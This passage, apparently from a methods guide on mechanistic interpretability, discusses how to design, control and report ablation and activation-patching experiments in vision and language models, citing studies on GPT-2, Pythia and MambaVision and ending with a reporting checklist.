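In MambaVision-T, real and shuffled ablations did almost the same damage. The average content effect was −0.016 points, with a 90% interval from −0.044 to 0.016. In an ordinary ablation study, the attention block L2B4 would have seemed the most important in the model, because removing it did 1.13 points of damage. But shuffled disturbances of the same size at that position did 1.29 points of damage. The model is sensitive to disturbance there, so the ablation alone is not evidence that the block's computation is especially important.

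The results for the other two models show that the test can detect content. But removing MambaVision's blocks also does little damage, which leaves little room for a content effect. The last column corrects for this by dividing the typical content effect by the typical damage. A value of 0 means shuffled disturbances reproduce all the damage, and 1 means the content effects are as large as the damage. By this measure, MambaVision-T resembles Swin-T, and DeiT-Small is the exception.

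A block with a content effect near zero may still compute something useful, because other blocks may compensate for its loss. Removing all six attention blocks of MambaVision-T together lowered the score by 20.6 points, about seven times the sum of their separate effects. Shuffled disturbances to the same six blocks lowered it by at most 7.8 points, even when the blocks in each stage shared a shuffle so that their disturbances could still add up. This difference makes it clear that what the attention blocks compute matters, even though single ablations do not reveal it.

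The shuffled disturbance also has effects of its own. In the first layer of DeiT-Small, it caused a drop of 10.1 points, compared with 1.4 for the real ablation. Shuffling can move large values into channels that are normally small, which may do more harm than removing the block. Kousar and Zia therefore repeated the MambaVision-T test by flipping the signs of randomly chosen channels, which leaves their magnitudes unchanged, and the average content effect was again close to zero. Relying on a single shuffle can also be misleading: for the first block of Swin-T, one shuffle gave an estimated content effect of 1.65 points, but the average over ten was 0.32.

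The test matches the size and location of a disturbance but not its direction. If later layers are very sensitive along the direction of the real ablation for reasons unrelated to content, the test still counts their response as an effect of content. The test also cannot separate the effect of a block's type from the effect of its depth, since MambaVision's attention blocks always come after its Mamba blocks within a stage.

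The replacement value also affects the size of the disturbance. Mean ablation removes an input's deviation from the mean, while resample ablation also adds another input's deviation, which makes the disturbance about $\sqrt 2$ times as large if the inputs are unrelated. Resampling did significantly more damage than mean ablation in seven of MambaVision-T's twelve blocks and significantly less in none. The larger disturbance, as well as misleading information, could therefore explain why resampling lowers a circuit's score.

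Applying the null to a single attention head requires choosing whether to shuffle the head's output before or after the projection $W_O$. Shuffling before the projection keeps the disturbance among the vectors that the head can write, but the projection may change the disturbance's length. Shuffling afterward preserves the length but may put the disturbance in directions the head never uses.

### Activations the model would not produce

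Replacing activations with zeros or shuffled vectors can put a model in a state that no input would produce, and so can less drastic interventions. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a geometric example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose the natural activations fill a disc of radius 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both in the disc, but copying the first coordinate of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside it. They also measured three intervention methods in real models, including patching with a difference of means, and each moved activations away from their natural distribution.

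This becomes a problem when the new state activates something that the model never uses on real inputs. In another of their examples, a small network answers "A" if any of its three hidden units is active, and one of these units computes

$$\max(0,\; h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4).$$

This unit is zero on every natural input. One class B input is (0, 0, 1, 0), and the mean difference between classes A and B is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding the difference gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), which sets the unit to 0.5 and leaves the other two units at zero. The network now outputs "A", as the researcher hoped, but only because of a unit that plays no part in how it normally classifies class A inputs.

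Some of these changes don't matter. If the next layer multiplies the activation $h + v$ by a matrix $W$, and the unnatural part $v$ satisfies $Wv = 0$, then $W(h + v) = Wh$ and the layer's output is unchanged. Grant and colleagues conclude that whether a divergence is harmful depends on the claim the experiment is meant to support. An intervention that works through an unused unit shows that changing this activation can control the answer, but it is poor evidence about how the model normally reaches that answer. They also warn that a change with no effect on the tested inputs may alter the answer on others.

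The reply that divergence is often harmless has some empirical support. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) added hidden pathways to four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways did nothing on ordinary test prompts, and switching them off showed which interventions depended on them. Distance from natural activations predicted this dependence poorly. On a task about "he" and "she", two standard distance measures did worse than chance, because interventions that succeeded through a hidden pathway often stayed closer to natural activations than those that didn't rely on one.

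Liu and Chen use a better test. They clamp the activation of every MLP neuron in later layers to the range it has on natural inputs with the same answer, then measure how much of the preference for that answer disappears. In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions depended heavily on neurons outside their natural range.

That figure is reassuring only about hidden pathways that push individual neurons out of range. The same criterion detected 80 to 94% of the affected interventions when the added pathways did this, but at most 2.6% when each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural. The interventions were also patches meant to change an answer on two or three simple tasks, so the figure does not apply to zero ablation, which can move activations much further.

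Trained interventions are a greater concern. Liu and Chen used training to find directions that change the model's answer when swapped between prompts. On the "he" and "she" task, 81 to 100% of the successful swaps worked through the added pathways when these pushed neurons out of range. Optimal ablation trains its replacement values, so it could act through unused pathways too, although Liu and Chen did not test this.

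### When to hold the rest of the model fixed

Researchers can prevent these reactions by freezing later heads or normalization, which makes sense when the hypothesis concerns a particular route. For example, if the claim is that a name mover writes "Mary" directly to the output, the reactions of backup heads obscure that direct effect. Freezing is also a natural way to test whether certain heads carry out the repair, or whether normalization causes an effect.

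Preventing the rest of the model from reacting to an ablation is the wrong choice for measuring how well the model would perform without a component, for example when planning to prune that component. The rest of the model will react after pruning, and those reactions will affect the model's performance.

Freezing also puts the model in an unnatural state. A frozen backup head writes what it would have written with the name movers present, but the residual stream no longer contains their output. With a frozen divisor, later layers receive a normalized vector whose standard deviation is no longer 1, the value it otherwise always has before the learned scale and shift. Clamping later units can also cause the layers after them to compensate, as Liu and Chen acknowledge about their own test.

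Gupta and colleagues provide a measure of how far this can go. They removed retrieval heads from six Pythia models, then repeated the ablation while holding the main backup heads, or both these and the copy-suppression heads, at their original outputs. The table shows three of the models, in logits:

| Model | Deficit | Harm with nothing frozen | Backup heads frozen | Both groups frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
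| Pythia-410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

Freezing raises the harm to about the size of the deficit in the smallest model, as expected if it only cancelled the repair, but to twice the deficit in Pythia-2.8B. A likely reason is that Gupta and colleagues chose backup heads whose reactions had helped. With those heads frozen, nothing offset the harmful reactions of the heads left unfrozen. Reported alone, the frozen result of 1.77 would overstate the removed heads' contribution by a factor of two, and the unfrozen 0.48 would understate it by about half.

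## Designing and reporting an ablation study

Ablating a head with the rest of the model frozen and ablating it with the rest free to react answer different questions, so a researcher has to settle the question before choosing a method. The other decisions then follow in order:

1. State the causal claim so that a result could contradict it. "Head L9H9 matters for IOI" is too vague. "At the last token of the prompt, the output of L9H9 raises the logit of the correct name relative to the repeated one" specifies a component, a position and an effect.
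2. Choose the site that matches the claim. In this case it is the head's 64 numbers at the input of $W_O$, at the last token only. For a claim about the direct route to the logits, the researcher would cut that connection instead.
3. Check the hook on the loaded model, for example by counting its calls and repeating an ablation with a known effect.
4. Choose the replacement value and the metric.
5. If the claim doesn't already name the components, select candidates on one part of the data.
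6. Test them on another part, against controls.
7. Change the choices that the claim should not depend on, such as the sentence template, and repeat the test.

*What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) recommends recording whether researchers made each decision before or after looking at the data. A researcher who tries three metrics and reports the one with the largest effect has used the test data to select the result.

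### Metrics at the floor and near the ceiling

Huang followed most of these steps in GPT-2 small, using the correct hook. The tasks were copying, as in the comparison of the two hooks, and sums such as "Q: 7+12=", with numbers up to 20. The model got 99.5% of the copying prompts right and none of the sums.

Accuracy on arithmetic was already 0%, so no ablation could lower it. When accuracy is near 100%, an ablation can lower it, but only by making another token more likely than the correct one. If an ablation reduces the correct word's probability from 90% to 60%, for example, accuracy stays the same, but log-probability falls by 0.41 nats, about the average effect of the heads Huang later selected. Huang therefore measured log-probability, which averaged −0.83 nats on copying and −7.44 on arithmetic, so it could still fall on both.

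A metric can have room to fall and still give a meaningless measurement. A log-probability of −7.44 corresponds to a probability of about 0.06%. A model that cannot add probably has no addition mechanism to damage, so a change in this log-probability may only reflect the probability the model assigns to certain numbers in general. In *MIB*, a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) advise studying tasks that the model performs well, and they measured 0% accuracy for GPT-2 small on addition.

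Measuring effects by probability can hide heads that work against the correct answer, because probability cannot fall below zero. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) changed the repeated name in IOI sentences so that the other name became correct. GPT-2 small then gave the original answer a probability of only 3%. They restored one head at a time to its output from the original sentence. Restoring L11H10, which works against the original answer, could lower that probability by at most 3 percentage points. It fell by 2.2 points, too little for the head to stand out from the others. The head did stand out when they measured the logit difference, which has no such limit.

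In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) prefer the logit difference to other metrics, partly because it responds more evenly than probability does. Adding 2 to a token's logit can raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

The logit difference can still mislead in a restoration experiment. Suppose the wrong name's logit is 3 higher than the correct name's on the corrupted prompt. A patch that only damages the model may make its output less certain and shrink this gap to 1. The logit difference then improves by 2, even though the patch restored nothing. Checking each name's log-probability separately would reveal this.

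### Held-out prompts and matched controls

If a researcher uses the same prompts to rank 144 heads and to measure the top five, part of the five heads' apparent effect is luck. Huang used 100 copying prompts to select the five heads whose removal lowered the log-probability most, and another 100 to measure their effect. On the new prompts, removing one of these heads lowered the log-probability by 0.412 nats on average (95% interval 0.353 to 0.474). The 144 heads ranked in almost the same order on both sets of prompts (rank correlation 0.974), so luck played little part in the selection.

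Both sets used the same word list and pattern. The split therefore protects against chance results but cannot show that the heads matter for other kinds of text. Mueller and colleagues use a stricter split for IOI, with a private test set of names and objects that do not appear in the public data.

Huang also compared the selected heads with random sets of five and with sets matched by layer. All effects in the table are in nats:

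| | GPT-2 small | DistilGPT2 |
|---|---|---|
| Selected heads, effect on copying | 0.412 | 0.586 |
| Random heads | 0.029 | 0.080 |
| Layer-matched heads | 0.051 | 0.054 |
| Selected heads, effect on copying minus effect on sums | 0.139 | 0.492 |
| Random heads, effect on copying minus effect on sums | 0.011 | 0.023 |
| p-value for the difference between tasks | 0.078 | 0.001 |

In GPT-2 small, the selected heads had a larger effect on copying than any of 1,000 random sets or 1,000 layer-matched sets. Matching by layer was a sensible precaution because three of the selected heads are in layer 0, where a change can affect everything that follows. Each matched set contained three different unselected heads from layer 0. Drawing each replacement separately could have picked the same head three times, or one of the selected heads.

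Huang computed these controls from the single-head effects already measured, so they required no extra forward passes but cannot show what happens when the model loses all five heads at once.

A fair control may need to match components by type as well as by number and layer, as Li and Subramani's does. In the two Gemma 2 models they studied, one search method produced circuits that were more than 90% MLPs, so a control of randomly chosen components, most of them heads, would have compared MLPs with heads. If the concern is that a location is sensitive to any change, the control can match the size of the disturbance, as Kousar and Zia's shuffled replacements do.

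A study that finds no effect also needs a positive control, an intervention that should have an effect. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested whether certain learned features of a model affect its prediction of related words. As a positive control, it removed the direction in activation space that most strongly raises a related word's logit. In one layer of Pythia-160M, the test detected the effect of this removal in 79% of cases. The test would miss some real effects, so a negative result for one feature is only moderate evidence that the feature has no effect.

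### Are the selected heads specific to copying?

Huang's five heads clearly matter more for copying than other heads do, but they may also matter for most other tasks. Their effect on copying exceeded their effect on sums by 0.139 nats. Removing them must therefore have lowered the log-probability of the correct sums by about 0.27 nats, two thirds of the effect on copying. Random sets of heads showed a difference at least as large in about 8% of draws.

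Huang had committed in advance to one larger run with 500 prompts per task. The effect on copying again exceeded both controls, but the difference between tasks shrank to 0.056 nats (p = 0.274). If the heads were specific to copying, more data should have made that clearer. DistilGPT2 did show a specific effect, so specificity may vary even between closely related models.

Sums are also a weak comparison because neither model can do them. A task of similar length and format that the model performs well would be better. Li and Subramani's comparison across six tasks is more informative because the models perform better than chance on all of them.

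Huang's conclusions rest on zero ablation, two models from the same family and one split of the prompts. Huang does not claim that the five heads compute induction, and the three in layer 0 cannot be induction heads, because an induction head uses information from a head in an earlier layer.

### What removal and restoration each support

A removal test damages a normal run, and a restoration test repairs a corrupted one. Heimersheim and Nanda explain the difference with two simple circuits. In the first, component C is active only if both A and B are, so removing either one breaks the behaviour, but restoring just one in a corrupted run changes nothing. In the second, C needs only one of the two, so restoring either is enough, and removing just one changes nothing. A study that uses only one kind of test would therefore miss both A and B in one of these circuits.

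The same disagreement occurs in real models. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* tested 405 features by removing and by activating each one. Removal gave evidence of the expected effect for 183 features, and activation did for 262. For 121 features (30%), only one of the two tests gave such evidence.

*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* selects heads with both tests. Let $\Delta$ be how far the model's preference between two answer words shifts when the prompt contains more of one symbol and less of the other. Let $\Delta_{\text{abl}}$ be the shift that remains after zeroing the heads, and $\Gamma$ the shift produced by giving the heads their average outputs from the other type of prompt. The scores are

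$$\text{removal} = 1 - \frac{|\Delta_{\text{abl}}|}{|\Delta|}, \qquad \text{restoration} = 1 - \frac{|\Delta - \Gamma|}{|\Delta|}.$$

Suppose the normal shift is 2 logits. If a shift of 0.3 remains after zeroing, the removal score is 0.85. If patching moves the preference by 2.5 logits, the restoration score is 0.75, because the formula penalizes overshooting. In Pythia-410M the results depended on the order of the symbols:

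| Order of the symbols B and C | Heads | Removal | Restoration | Removal, layer-matched random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All B first | 1 | 0.906 | 0.974 | 0.020 |
| All C first | 12 | 0.655 | 0.759 | 0.043 |
| Alternating | 3 | 0.916 | 0.914 | 0.061 |
| Random | about 7 | 0.866 | 0.823 | 0.069 |

A high removal score alone could come from general damage. If zeroing the heads left the model unable to respond to the symbols at all, the shift would disappear whether or not those heads carried the count. A high restoration score makes this less likely, because it means the heads' outputs move the preference by about the right amount in the right direction. But a high restoration score alone doesn't rule out that other heads carry the same information, in which case the shift would survive removing the selected heads.

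A set of heads that passes both tests may not be the only one that does. When the study repeated its search with symbols in random order, it found different sets. Two of them shared only five heads out of nine in total, although removal scores varied little across runs (standard deviation 0.021). A high restoration score also does not show that the selected heads could do the task alone, because the rest of the model stays active during the test.

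The search method can affect which components a circuit contains more than the task does. Li and Subramani used two methods to search for circuits of heads and MLPs. The two methods' circuits for the same task shared on average 23% of their combined components, while circuits that one of the methods found for two different tasks shared 56%. Successful tests of one circuit therefore cannot rule out a different circuit for the same task.

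*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends checking that patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement circuit preserves it, and the effect carries over to new examples. This is a high standard, but each result rules out a different alternative explanation. Checking new examples tests whether a result reflects the mechanism or only the prompts used to find it.

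### Changing what the claim should not depend on

If some heads help a model weigh evidence, their effect should not depend on artificial symbols. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* tested this in Pythia-410M with eight heads selected on symbol prompts that asked for "yes" or "no". The new prompts contained 16 short reports, such as "the item is open", and asked which of two states had more support. Removing the eight heads lowered accuracy from 77.2% by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 points for random heads from the same layers. Removing eight heads selected on the reports lowered it by 15.2 points.

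The transfer was therefore partial. The heads may weigh evidence, or they may only help to write "yes" or "no". Results with different answer words suggest the second explanation. Heads selected with "various" and "successful" as the answers had an average removal score of 0.77 with "yes" and "no", but only 0.38 with "cat" and "dog". Across 256 pairs of answer words and all four symbol orders, a fixed set of heads passed the study's thresholds for both scores (0.85 for removal and 0.70 for restoration) in only 6% of cases. A claim about these heads should therefore specify the answer words.

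Researchers should decide beforehand which changes to an experiment ought to leave its result intact, because a result can fail to hold after a change without counting against the claim. For example, the study's interventions act at the last token of the prompt. Moving them to the symbols themselves reduced the removal scores to 0.06 or less, which is consistent with a claim about the last token.

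Another common assumption is that a head's effect stays the same when a different head changes. Kadu and colleagues tested this for the S-inhibition heads and name movers of the IOI circuit. Let $Y(u, v)$ be the logit difference when the S-inhibition head has replacement output $u$ and the name mover has replacement output $v$, and write 0 for a head's normal output. The test needs four measurements:

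$$T = Y(u, v) - Y(u, 0) - Y(0, v) + Y(0, 0)$$

Suppose the logit difference is normally 3.5, falls to 3.0 when only the name mover changes, to 2.5 when only the S-inhibition head changes, and to 2.0 when both change. Changing the name mover lowers the logit difference by 0.5 whether or not the S-inhibition head changes, so $T = 0$. Ordinary patching of single heads cannot produce all four values, because the name mover recomputes its output when only the S-inhibition head is patched. Measuring $Y(u, 0)$ requires holding the name mover's output fixed.

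Within a run, the typical value of $T$ was 2.6% of the name mover's usual effect and the largest was 17.4% (both figures are medians across runs). The assumption is therefore a good approximation on average for these heads. But the experiment fixes the name mover's output, so it leaves out the main way S-inhibition heads influence name movers, which is by changing where the name movers attend.

Kadu and colleagues then registered their criteria and repeated the test on 24 new prompts. The effects were small enough in all eight sentence templates, but the comparison with control heads was inconclusive. In 157 of 268 control measurements, $T$ was no more than ten times the numerical noise. The controls were also in layers 0 to 3 and the S-inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8, so even a clear difference could have been due to depth. Their rule required every criterion to be met, so they still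 call the result exploratory.

### Default methods or methods that follow from the question

As a default, Zhang and Nanda recommend corrupting a prompt by replacing its key words with similar ones instead of adding random noise to the words' embeddings. In their experiments, the name mover heads gave 58% of their attention to the correct name on normal prompts. Noise reduced this to 26%, with 21% going to the other name, while swapping words preserved the usual pattern with the names' roles reversed. Zhang and Nanda suggest that noise disrupted the mechanism as well as removing information. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend activation patching over zero or mean ablation in most situations, because a well-chosen pair of prompts isolates one difference.

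Miller and colleagues argue that the test has to match the claim and that the replacement value partly defines the task, and they don't recommend a single method. For example, patching between two IOI prompts would miss the components that make GPT-2 output a name at all, because both prompts require one.

Zhang and Nanda's results support choosing the question before the method. When they corrupted only the second mention of the repeated name, their tests missed most of the three main name movers. When they corrupted the first mention and the other name, almost every variant found all three. Both procedures follow their default of swapping similar words, but they trace different information. Heimersheim and Nanda also vary their advice with the purpose. To explore a model, they recommend changing one detail of the prompt and patching components one at a time. To confirm a circuit, they recommend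 varying everything the hypothesis covers and patching all the components outside the circuit together.

Mueller and colleagues fix the method for a different reason, which is to make search methods comparable. Each prompt in MIB has set counterfactual versions, and every circuit faces the same test at several sizes. They also separate two meanings of faithfulness. With $m$ as the logit difference, $C$ as the circuit, $N$ as the full model and $\varnothing$ as the model with everything ablated, they define

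$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)} .$$

Two scores resolve the ambiguity of a faithfulness score $f$ above 100%. The first averages $f$ over circuit sizes and measures how well the circuits perform, so higher is better. The second averages $|1 - f|$ and measures how far the circuits' behavior is from the model's, so 0 is best. A search method whose circuits had $f = 1.3$ at every size would score 1.3 on the first and 0.3 on the second.

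Counterfactual prompts worked best in some of MIB's tests but not all. On IOI in GPT-2 small, one gradient-based search scored 0.03 on the second measure, where lower is better, when it used counterfactual prompts, compared with 0.28 with means and 0.29 with optimized constants. Mueller and colleagues expected this advantage because the benchmark also uses counterfactual prompts to test the circuits. On a model trained to contain a known IOI circuit, the same search ranked the true edges slightly better with means (AUC 0.78) than with counterfactual prompts (0.73).

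Default settings are reasonable for starting to explore a model, and a benchmark needs them. Once a researcher has a specific claim, its wording should determine the intervention site, the positions and the replacement value. Defaults can fill in whatever the claim leaves open.

### What to report

A reader should be able to reconstruct the intervention without guessing. Huang saved the model revisions, software versions, random seeds and the effect of every head. Repeating all three runs reproduced the result files exactly, except for the timestamps.

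The table below lists what an ablation report should contain. Its entries describe a hypothetical test of the claim about L9H9 at the start of this section.

| Item | Illustrative entry for one IOI head |
|---|---|
| Claim | At the last prompt token, the output of L9H9 raises the logit of the correct name relative to the repeated one |
| Model revision and software | GPT-2 small, with the exact revision identifier and library versions; 32-bit precision; weights not processed after loading |
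| Tensor and slice | Input of `c_proj` in block 9, channels `576:640` |
| Before or after projection | Before $W_O$ |
| Positions | The last real token of each prompt, located separately in case of padding |
| Steps | One forward pass over the prompt; no generated text |
| Node or edge | Node: every later component can receive the change |
| Replacement value | Mean output of L9H9 at the last token, computed separately for each sentence template |
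| Reference data | 100 sentences per template with three unrelated names, none of them in the test set |
| Frozen parts | None; later heads, MLPs and normalization recompute |
| Metric | Fall in the average logit difference, with a 95% interval over prompts; log-probability of each name reported separately |
| Selection and test data | Head chosen in advance from the published circuit; 500 new prompts for the test |
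| Controls | The same replacement in block 9 heads outside the published circuit; a shuffled change of equal size to L9H9; as a positive control, joint resampling of the three main name movers |
| Planned variations | Resampling instead of the mean; both name orders; templates not used before |
| Hook checks | One call per forward pass; only the chosen slice changes; original logits return after removal |
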